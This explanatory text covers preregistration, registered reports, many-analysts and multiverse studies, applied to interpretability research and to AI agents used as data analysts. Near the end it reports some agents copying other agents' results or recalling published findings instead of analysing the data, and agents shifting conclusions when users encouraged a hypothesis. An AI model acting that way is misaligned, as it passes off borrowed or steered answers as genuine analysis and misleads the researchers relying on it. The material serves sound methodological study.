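To compare the feature with its controls, she needs an interval for the difference between their effects. A significant effect for the feature and a nonsignificant one for the controls don't show that the two effects differ. For example, a fall of 0.30 with an interval from 0.21 to 0.39 is significant, and a fall of 0.20 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.42 is not, but the difference between them is only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

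## Registering the plan and having it reviewed before the results

Even if a researcher has written down what she will conclude from every possible result, she can still edit the plan while it is only on her laptop. Readers have little reason to believe the plan came before the results unless she registers a dated copy that she can't change. She can do this alone in an afternoon. She can also submit the plan to reviewers, who take weeks but may find mistakes while she can still correct them.

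### Three ways to date a plan

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a dated copy of the plan that the researcher can't alter, though she can keep it private until she has finished the study.

Many machine learning teams use version control instead. A commit is a saved snapshot of a set of files, and its identifier depends on the contents of those files and on the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old file therefore changes every later identifier. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) committed each plan as a plain text file to a public repository before the pilot. A commit's date is less reliable, because it comes from the clock of the computer that made the commit, and the owner can set that clock. The owner can also replace the whole history with a rewritten one. A reader should therefore look for the date on which an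 outside server received the commit.

A third option is to publish a hash of the plan. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The researchers post the string publicly and release the plan with their results. This suits a team that fears losing its idea to a rival. If the plan is short enough to guess, they should add a line of random characters before hashing it, because otherwise the rival can hash a few hundred guesses and look for a match.

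| Method | What a reader can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The plan existed in this wording on the site's date | Whether the team has other, hidden entries |
| Commit in a public repository | The order of the plan, its amendments and the code | The date, if only the author's computer recorded it |
| Published hash | This exact file existed when the string appeared | How many strings the team published for other plans |

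A team could post hashes of 20 plans, each about a different feature, and later reveal only the one that worked. Even if none of the features has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass a 5% test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that no preregistration form can stop a dishonest researcher from making several registrations or registering a study she has already run. A public list that lets teams add plans but not remove them is a partial remedy. The compression project keeps such a list and has a rule that negative results are publishable.

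Commits suit interpretability research, where plans often change, because they can record when each amendment was made. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a project on AI systems that look for errors in code and scientific work, the team registered its studies before the first model call in all but two of the studies that called a model. It numbered later amendments and recorded in each what it knew at the time. In the studies of general code, the team committed every amendment before the step concerned. In the science studies, one amendment was in the same commit as the test items it governed, and another came after two pilot readings. The paper reports both exceptions, so a reader can discount those two steps and keep the rest.

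### When a run takes minutes

All three methods show that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the team didn't yet know the result. In field research the difference is small, since a plan dated March cannot draw on nests built in May. In interpretability, the network and the text usually exist before the plan does, so a team could run the test, write the plan and register it on the same day with a genuine time stamp. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, states that its registration predates its preprint, which does not show that the plan came before the analysis.

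The researcher can close this gap by testing on something that does not exist when she registers, such as text published after that date, recordings made next spring, or a network that nobody has trained yet. She can also let chance choose the test data. For example, she can register a rule that turns next week's lottery numbers into a random seed, then use the seed to draw 1,000 passages from a very large corpus. She may already know roughly how her feature behaves across the corpus, but she cannot have picked the 1,000 passages where it behaves best. If neither option is practical, a colleague can hold the data and record when he released them.

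### Grading what the authors already know

Peer Community In Registered Reports is a free platform, run by researchers, that reviews registered reports from any field. It accepts studies of existing data but grades them by how much the authors already know. Its *Guide for Reviewers* defines six eligible levels. The examples in the right-hand column come from the birdsong study.

| Level | Position of the authors | Example |
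|---|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet | Next spring's broods |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they have had no access | Chick counts that an ornithologist keeps under lock |
| 4 | The authors certify that they have had no access, without proof | A public archive that nobody on the team has downloaded |
| 3 | They have access but certify that they have not looked | Downloaded files that nobody has opened |
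| 2 | They have looked, but not at all the key variables | Activations seen, chick counts unseen |
| 1 | They have seen the key variables but not run the planned analysis | Activations and counts both seen, never compared |

At levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to add safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who works on disguised data. Authors who already know the outcome of the planned analysis are not eligible. A study that uses several datasets gets the lowest level among them, and the platform displays that level beside the abstract. Pilot data do not affect the level, so searching ten thousand features does not lower it if the test uses other recordings.

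This scale is hard to apply to activations. If no one has run the network on a text, the activations do not exist, and a team could claim level 6. But the same team can create them in minutes and delete them without a trace. It makes more sense to grade access to the network and the text. A study would then reach level 6 only if the network or the text did not exist yet, and level 5 if someone outside the team held the text and could vouch for it. Most work on public language models and public text would be at level 4, where readers depend on the team's word.

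### The two stages

Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the proposal for registered reports to 2012. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, mention a forerunner. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a practice in which experimenters stated their problem, hypotheses and design before they began. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

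The terms still cause confusion. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats "preregistration" and "registered report" as synonyms, so readers who see either term should check whether anyone reviewed the plan.

At Stage 1 of a registered report, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods, analysis plan and any pilot results. Reviewers for PCI Registered Reports ask whether the question is valid, the hypotheses are plausible and the methods are sound. They also ask whether the plan is detailed enough to rule out hidden flexibility, and whether it includes quality checks that do not depend on the hypothesis. They are not allowed to consider novelty or importance. Authors who test hypotheses must fill in a table that links each hypothesis to a sample size, a statistical test, a reason for the chosen effect size and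 an interpretation of every outcome. In the same table, they must state which theory the results could show to be wrong.

The first round of review takes about four to eight weeks. Authors can shorten the wait by sending a one-page summary first. The platform then books reviewers for a particular week, at least six weeks ahead, and the authors write the full plan in the meantime.

A plan that passes review receives in-principle acceptance. The platform must then accept the finished article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. It registers the plan on the Open Science Framework, either publicly or under an embargo of up to four years. If the authors later withdraw, for example because the results are disappointing, the platform publishes the plan and their reason for withdrawing.

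At Stage 2 the authors add the results and a discussion, and the reviewers return to check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the results. The reviewers cannot reopen the research question or the methods. If they notice a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the authors usually add a paragraph on limitations.

### A birdsong feature at both stages

Suppose the researcher wants to submit her claim about feature 88, which responds to a short buzzing note. In the pilot section, she reports the search that led to the claim, including how many features, layers and labels she tried. The plan contains the frozen files, the predicted fall of 0.4 chicks when she removes the feature, the smallest fall of interest, the matched control features and the table of verdicts.

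A reviewer might point out that all the held-out recordings come from one wood, and ask her to add recordings from other woods or narrow the claim. Another might ask when she will discard a recording. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*, a journal's advice to authors, lists insufficient detail first among its reasons for rejecting plans before review, and says authors commonly neglect the rules for excluding data. The rules have to cover both whole participants and single observations, here males and recordings.

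A third reviewer might want a positive control. The favourite example in the PCI guide is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. The equivalent here would be a direction that the researcher has calculated to lower the predicted number of chicks. Reviewers can require such changes for acceptance.

If the network, the autoencoder and the held-out recordings are all public, a reviewer in interpretability, unlike one in psychology, can run the planned test in an evening and then judge the plan knowing the result. To prevent this, the researcher should give reviewers the network and the autoencoder but withhold the recordings until the plan has been accepted.

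If the researcher finds after acceptance that she cannot follow the plan exactly, say because some recordings are corrupt, she has to consult the editor before she finishes collecting data. The acceptance stands if the changes are small, but a plan with larger changes has to go back to Stage 1.

Suppose she runs the test and notices that removing the feature has most of its effect on recordings made at dawn, a pattern she had not planned to look for. She can report this at Stage 2 under a heading such as "Exploratory analyses", with suitable caveats, but she should not rest her conclusions entirely on it. Reviewers may suggest further analyses of the dawn recordings, but they can insist only if her conclusions require them. She may not add an unregistered study to the article, but she can propose a new study as an incremental registration. The platform then accepts the first study and tries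 to speed up the review of the second.

### Formats for exploratory work

A registered report does not need a hypothesis. PCI Registered Reports also accepts plans to measure or estimate something, so an interpretability team could propose to estimate what share of an autoencoder's feature labels pass a test on new text. The reviewers would examine how the team planned to sample features and score labels.

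For long projects, authors can submit one Stage 1 plan that leads to several articles. One article might test what the network does with the buzzing note, and another whether the males that sing it raise more chicks. The plan must state what each article will cover. If the team withdraws one, the others keep their acceptance but must link to a public notice of the withdrawal. A team can also leave the exact analysis open, as long as the analyst works on disguised data and the plan describes the disguise in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

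Much interpretability work resembles qualitative research because it consists of reading and sorting examples. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a proposal by Haven and Van Grootel to treat qualitative registrations as living documents that researchers update as they go. They also list questions to answer before an error analysis: what kinds of error the researchers expect, how they will sample the outputs, how many people will judge them, and whether the categories will be fixed in advance. A researcher about to read the passages that activate a feature could answer the same questions in half an hour, and would then notice more easily when she changed her mind about the label.

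### Do registered reports find fewer effects?

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias in registered reports, less inflation of the false positive rate, or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

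There are other possible explanations for the difference. Authors may choose registered reports when they expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication, when they are testing a risky hypothesis, or when they are replicating a finding they already doubt. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because authors were not randomly assigned to a format.

A little arithmetic helps to show how far the rivals can go. If a share *t* of the tested hypotheses is true and false ones pass 5% of the time, then

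share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

With 90% power, a success rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true, which is plausible for a mixture of new ideas and doubtful old ones. The same formula cannot produce 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the tests would succeed. The rival explanations can account for a low rate in registered reports, but the rate in standard papers still implies either that power was nearly perfect and almost all the hypotheses were true, or that results were reported selectively.

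It is less clear whether registration without review has a similar effect. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 related unregistered studies. They expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of others, with median effects of 0.16 and 0.36, but its preregistered group included registered reports.

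These findings are compatible with the idea that the guarantee of publication accounts for much of the effect of registered reports. A team with an ordinary registration still has to persuade a journal to publish a null result, and its registered plan may be too vague to constrain the study.

Authors who have been through the process seem satisfied with it. In a survey reported on Cardiff University's *Registered Reports* site, 30 of 34 people who had used PCI Registered Reports thought reviewers had about the right amount of power over their design, and two thought reviewers had too much. Of 37 respondents, 34 would submit there again. The survey may have missed people who gave up early. All this evidence comes mainly from psychology and neighbouring fields, so it may not apply to ecology or interpretability.

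### Machine learning's earlier attempts

Computer vision researchers held a small trial of registered reports in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a larger one as a workshop in 2020. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers complained that the field rewards papers for beating the best score on a benchmark. Researchers leave out negative results, and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. Authors at the workshop therefore submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design.

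*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, the proceedings edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, contains 23 papers on topics from hand poses to video generation. A second workshop followed in 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues write in *The pre-registration workshop* that they had received several requests to repeat the workshop. But the main conferences did not adopt the format. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, AI venues still do not require preregistration.

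Other researchers tried to make registration easier. For experiments on language models, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed questions about the hypotheses, variables, parameter settings, data splits and planned analysis. They also urged the field's journals to offer registered reports, since they knew of none that did. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models that predict outcomes. With its template, researchers fix the data, transformations, measures of success and baselines before anyone touches the test set. A blog post on the proposal, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, says that a form cannot guarantee that test data will stay out of training. Having to describe the test set beforehand may still help researchers notice the mistake.

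Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's best argument is that if authors have to register before the data exist, each dataset supports only one registered study, and few language papers introduce a new dataset. Zeny answers that more new test sets would be a good thing. This problem affects interpretability researchers less than most, because they can usually find fresh text, but it remains when the claim needs medical outcomes or chick counts.

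Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One successful setting shows that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. This is true of claims such as "this architecture improves translation". It applies less to a prediction about one named feature in one file, where a fall clearly smaller than 0.2 is enough to refute the claim.

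His remaining worries are about incentives. Teams might register ideas early just to claim them, or defend a hypothesis harder once their names are on it. Supervisors might steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require registration only for confirmatory work in areas where errors are costly, such as medicine and law. By that standard, work on the Alzheimer's biomarkers would need a registered plan, but work on a feature in a small language model would not. They would exempt other work because they think the field corrects mistakes quickly, but that depends on somebody repeating the work.

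Waiting for human reviewers is a drawback in a fast-moving field, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to review its reports. Several studies needed between 3 and 11 rounds of review, and the main one needed 21. In every case the second-to-last round still found substantive problems, so a clean final round is weak evidence that none remain. The paper found the reviews reliable when they recomputed figures and unreliable when they interpreted them. Astra was also hardly independent, since it was one of the systems under study and one of the two raters that supplied labels. PCI Registered Reports forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI.

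### A template for experiments on AI agents

The most detailed recent proposal is Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It addresses behavioural experiments on language models, such as those testing whether models bargain or misjudge risks as people do.

Her template starts with the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, and the limits on length and retries. Researchers using a model through a company's servers also record the date, because the company may change the model without renaming it. All researchers copy in every prompt word for word and disclose how they arrived at it. They then name the main outcome, the test and the decision rule, and say how they will handle refused or garbled answers. If another model scores the answers, they include its version and instructions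 too.

Researchers who promise a robustness check have to list all the models and prompts beforehand and report the results for every one. If the design depends on a pilot, researchers using the template set rules in advance for how the pilot results will change it. One of Vaccaro's examples is to switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Researchers also state what they will share and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

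To show what is at stake, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She varied six choices:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 distances of the anchor × 3 ways of presenting it × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430 specifications

An index of 0 means no anchoring, and studies of people typically find 0.3 to 0.6. Her results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models and report consistent human-like anchoring, or pick a different set and report none.

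The demonstration shows how much freedom researchers have, but probably overstates it for a competent study. Each of the 2,430 results uses a single question. Most researchers would average over all five, which would leave 486 specifications and should narrow the spread. Some of the variation may also be real. For example, two models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and a paper that reports both is not exploiting flexibility. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models anchor.

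### Six objections

Horton and colleagues, economists who run experiments on language models, see little benefit in registering a study that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because researchers can keep trying specifications until one works. She points to PROSPERO, a widely endorsed registry for reviews of medical studies, where review authors can also reanalyse existing material at almost no cost. She is right about the temptation, but she overstates the remedy when she says that registration restores the friction that cost used to provide, because a team can still run the experiment before filling in the form.

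A related objection is that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's answer is that they should disclose their pilot history, though they could lie about it at some risk to their reputations. For interpretability, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the recommended procedure is to choose the feature that worked best during exploration, register it, and then test it on other data.

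Others fear that compulsory registration would stop researchers from making unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still report surprises if they label them, and that a surprise gains credibility when a registered follow-up confirms it. This answers the worry about individual discoveries, but not Socart's worry that students will avoid exploratory projects if registered papers carry more prestige.

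She responds to the other three objections more briefly. Registration does not commit anyone to significance tests, since a plan can specify an estimate or a prediction score instead. If a single specification seems arbitrary, researchers can register several and a rule for combining the results. Publishing code, which some regard as sufficient, lets others repeat the final analysis but does not reveal the analyses the team abandoned.

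### What an interpretability template would need

Most of Vaccaro's fields carry over with small changes.

| Field in the template | Use in an interpretability plan |
|---|---|
| Model version and file hash | Keep, and add the same details for the autoencoder |
| Randomness settings and length limits | Keep if the network generates text |
| Full prompts | Keep, and identify the text corpus |
| Pilot history | Keep, counting features, layers, dictionary sizes and labels tried |
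| Main outcome, test and decision rule | Keep |
| Scoring model and its instructions | Keep for any model that writes or scores labels |
| Refused or garbled answers | Replace with rules for features that are active too rarely to test |
| List of robustness checks | Keep, listing seeds, layers and thresholds |
| Statement that data collection has not begun | Rewrite |

The template lacks fields for the inside of the network, which behavioural experiments do not examine. It has no place for a feature's index, position and threshold, or for the examples behind its label. It also has no place for how the researcher will edit an activation, by how much, or which control features she will edit for comparison. She would also have to state whether the claim is about the network or the world, how she divided the data and what counts as one independent unit. A validity gate, such as a minimum detection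 rate on positive controls, needs its own line.

The closing statement needs rewriting because "data collection has not begun" means little when the data are activations that anyone on the team can produce within a few hours. A more useful version would name everyone who has had access to the held-out text, state whether anyone has run the network on it, and give the date the team will first do so.

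## Giving the same question to many independent analysts

A registered plan commits a researcher to one analysis out of the many she could have defended. Suppose she removes feature 88, which responds to the buzzing note, and the predicted number of chicks falls by 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.50. The interval reflects the uncertainty from using a particular sample of recordings, but not from her choice of layer, her way of removing the feature or her rule for discarding noisy recordings. A colleague who registered different choices just as carefully might have reported a fall of 0.15.

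In a many-analysts study, independent teams answer the same question from the same data, and each team chooses its own methods. Any differences between the answers therefore come from the teams' choices and mistakes. The spread of answers shows how much a conclusion depends on who did the analysis.

### Four studies with human teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams received records of 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the referees those players had met during their careers.

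The organisers compared the answers as odds ratios. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They argued most about whether to control for a player's club and league, because the dataset recorded only his current ones and he might have received his red cards while playing elsewhere. One team leader found that these controls might explain why some teams had no significant result. Teams also differed in how they handled repeated observations of the same player or referee. Of the 15 teams that modelled differences between players or referees, 12 found a significant effect, compared with four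 of the eight that only adjusted their standard errors. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the variation in results.

The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.0 and 1.5. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was compatible with a large effect in either direction.

Brain imaging leaves analysts even more choices. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, and the teams had to say yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams processed the scans the same way, and they disagreed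 substantially on most of the hypotheses. Explanations for the disagreement include the teams' software and their corrections for multiple testing. Researchers who bet on the outcome beforehand overestimated how many significant findings the teams would report, even when they knew the dataset.

The yes-or-no format accounts for some of this disagreement. Each team first calculated a map of how strongly every point in the brain responded, then applied a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3.1, a team that measures 3.0 answers no and a team that measures 3.2 answers yes, although their measurements are nearly the same. *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists display their results, notes that the maps of a large group of teams were strongly correlated before anyone applied a cut-off, and that people who cite the study seldom mention this.

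In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) gave 174 teams two unpublished ecological datasets. One was for estimating how the number of siblings in a nest affects the growth of young blue tits, and the other for estimating how grass cover affects the number of new Eucalyptus seedlings. The analyses produced 141 usable effects. The blue tit estimates consistently pointed to poorer growth in larger broods but ranged from a large effect to almost none. The Eucalyptus estimates ranged from weakly negative to weakly positive, with some extreme values. According to a co-author's summary, neither the teams' methods nor the peer reviews of their analyses explained the differences.

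The most recent of the four took place in March 2026, when 18 teams analysed electrical recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice. Its organisers describe it in The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers*. One question was which area, if any, had the most sharp-wave ripples (brief bursts of rhythmic activity). Twelve of 17 teams answered that there was no difference, but some of them had found almost no ripples in any area, while others had found up to ten a minute in each.

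The teams had defined a ripple differently. Some applied a threshold to the filtered signal, some also required a second electrical event at the same moment, and some judged partly by eye. The teams split almost evenly across the available answers to two questions about how the areas or cells influence one another. They agreed much more on a fourth question, about decoding information from the recordings, probably because classification accuracy is a well-defined number.

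### Vague questions and weak analyses

Critics of these studies argue that much of the spread in results reflects how the organisers worded the question. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, itself a multi-analyst study, describes a reanalysis of the football project in which sociologists found four interpretations of the research question and attributed the variation in results to that lack of clarity. The ripple organisers would accept part of this criticism, since they deliberately left their questions vague to imitate the ambiguity researchers face every day.

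Critics also argue that some of the analyses were poor. The same article cites a second reanalysis of the football data, which found that teams got more similar results when their peers had more confidence in their methods. Silberzahn and colleagues had reported that peer ratings did not explain the variation. Both findings could be true if the highly rated teams' estimates were no higher or lower on average than the others, but were closer together. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of an optical method of brain imaging, also gives the critics some support, as its title indicates.

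Third, statistical significance exaggerates disagreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significant and negative, 17% were significant and positive, and the rest were not significant. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) replied that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. If the organisers had registered 0.1 as the smallest effect of interest, at least 90% of the estimates would have been too small to meet it.

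These criticisms explain only part of the disagreement. The blue tit estimates differed in size as well as significance, and the reviewers' opinions did not account for that. Breznau and colleagues could not trace 95% of the variation in their results to any identifiable decision. Vague questions also matter in published papers, because the researchers had to interpret their question too and readers see only the interpretation they chose. The spread in a many-analysts study is therefore a fair measure of how much one published answer could have differed, but it overstates how much careful analysts would disagree about a precise question.

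### Giving a network to several teams

For an interpretability study, the organisers would fix the network, the inputs and the question. Each team would choose its method, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and then the layer, the feature and the metric for judging a feature's importance.

The choice of metric alone can change the answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the most important component can change when researchers switch from probabilities to logits, the raw scores from which a network calculates probabilities. Suppose component A raises the logit of the right answer by 1 on prompts where the network is already 99% sure, and component B raises it by 0.5 on prompts where the network is undecided. A has twice the effect on the logit, but it raises the probability only from 99% to 99.6%, while B raises it from 50%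 to 62%. Two teams will therefore name different components if one uses logits and the other uses probabilities, even though neither has made a mistake.

Comparing answers is harder than in the football study, where every team estimated the same relationship. One team may name feature 88 in layer 6, while another names a direction that its probe found in layer 9. The organisers can't match the two by index, or reliably by direction, because even autoencoders that differ only in random seed learn different features. They can instead ask every team for code that removes its feature, run the code on the same recordings, and compare how the network's predictions change.

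If two edits have similar effects, the organisers can also apply them together to test whether the features lie on the same pathway. Suppose each edit alone lowers the predicted number of chicks by 0.3. Together they should also lower it by about 0.3 if the features share a pathway, because the first edit has already blocked the signal, or by closer to 0.6 if the pathways are separate. Other parts of the network may compensate for either edit, so this test is only a guide.

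Organisers should collect numbers in common units as well as verdicts, because analysts can reach the same verdict from different observations, as the ripple study shows. Other researchers may also need these numbers to reuse the results. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of multi-analyst studies in the social sciences, could use only three because the others did not provide comparable effect sizes and standard errors for every analyst. It left out the brain-imaging study because its teams had answered yes or no.

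### When several explanations fit

Teams that study a network may also disagree because more than one explanation is correct by the field's own tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps:

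| Inputs A, B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm calculates "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 when both of those values are 1. Another calculates "A only" and "B only", and outputs 1 when either value is 1.

A researcher can use patching to find out which algorithm the network follows. Under the first algorithm, copying the value of "A or B" from a run on the input 1, 0 into a run on 0, 0 should change the output from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried such patches for both algorithms and many groups of neurons. They found that 159 ways of locating an algorithm in the network passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

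They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then asking what the neurons in each part do. The 85 parts they found had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they repeated the work on many small networks, none had only one interpretation by this method, and fewer than 2% had only one by the method of swaps.

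The counts overstate the problem somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation when it appears in different neurons. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, although adding tasks beyond the fourth made no clear difference. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, so it is unknown how often several explanations fit the same behavior in one.

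Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. But a researcher who claims that the network calculates "A or B" has to rule out the alternatives. She may never think of them if she works alone, and a many-analysts study makes it more likely that another team will propose one.

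Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and others in 2023 and Stander and others in 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. In 2025 Wu and others showed that both were partly right, but could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. The first two teams might have discovered this sooner if they had worked on the same network and exchanged their tests.

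Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published interpretability papers, and could revise their posts at any time. Guidelines for auditors would be based on these discussions, and another system would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Many such discussions already take place on forums and chat servers, where they are easy to lose. The proposal is untested and would need many volunteers, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have refined it in practice. The platform would also collect objections mostly after publication, whereas a many-analysts study produces rival analyses before anyone has settled on an answer.

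### One team, every combination

Recruiting dozens of teams takes a lot of time and effort. The football project took 20 months. A quicker substitute is a multiverse analysis, in which one team lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. For feature 88, three layers, four cut-offs, three ways of removing the feature and five rules for excluding recordings would give 180 analyses. A script can often run them all overnight, and a script also produced the 2,430 specifications in the anchoring demonstration.

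A multiverse can also show which choice matters. For example, the predicted number of chicks might fall by more than 0.2 in 85 of the 90 analyses that use one pair of options, but in only five of the 90 that use another. If so, the conclusion depends on which pair the researcher uses, and she has to defend her choice.

The main weakness is that one team writes the list, so any option nobody on the team thought of is left out, however many combinations they run. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers recovered 1,120 analytic choices from the work of AI analysts and compared them with a fixed list. About a third were missing from the fixed list, and at least one of the missing choices changed a conclusion.

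The results also depend on which options the team lists. If the list includes four nearly identical cut-offs that favour the claim and one that doesn't, 80% of the analyses will support the claim. Unsuitable analyses can miss a real effect, which makes a true claim look weaker. *Multiverse simulation to explore the impact of analytical choices* suggests first finding out which analyses can detect a well-established effect, such as the slower responses people give when a colour word is printed in a different colour. An interpretability team could plant a known mechanism in a network and drop the analyses that fail to find it.

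### AI agents as analysts

Agents built on language models can now write and run an analysis without help, so a researcher can use hundreds of them as analysts for little money. It is less clear whether they vary as human analysts do.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, adapted a study by Menkveld and others in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market. The human study took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao gave ten years of trading data to 150 agents, 100 based on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

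The agents disagreed mostly because of choices that human analysts also make. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6%. Both can be true when the share price rises, so this disagreement came from a vague question rather than a faulty analysis.

But the agents explored fewer options than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the method of relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year. The agents' choices also depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics, while every Opus agent used another. When Gao and Xiao tried 35 agents based on OpenAI models, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A hundred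 runs of one model are therefore more like repeated attempts by one analyst, whose choices vary, than the work of a hundred analysts.

For the football data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses concluded that skin tone made a difference. On a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes), the agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters, near 40 and 70, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. Two groups of analysts can thus give a similar percentage of positive answers but disagree among themselves in different ways.

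The agents' results can vary even when the question is precise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told their agents exactly which quantity to estimate and still got conflicting conclusions on all three datasets. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ between runs of one model with identical settings. Even the way the code broke ties when sorting records caused some of the differences.

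Bertran and colleagues also showed that users can easily steer the agents. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraging others to search for supporting results. Between these two extremes, the share of agents that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including 57% of those with the strongest encouragement, but a gap remained among the runs it approved. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible had much less effect. A plan that uses agents therefore needs the details of prompts and models included in Vaccaro's template, the number of runs, and a commitment to report every run.

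Agents have to work in isolation. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, some found and copied other agents' results. When agents later received written reviews from other agents, the spread of their results barely changed, but many switched methods after seeing the five top-rated reports. Of those that had measured volume in dollars, 87% changed to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares changed to dollars. Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published football result instead of analysing the data. An agent asked about a famous circuit in GPT-2 could also recall the published result.

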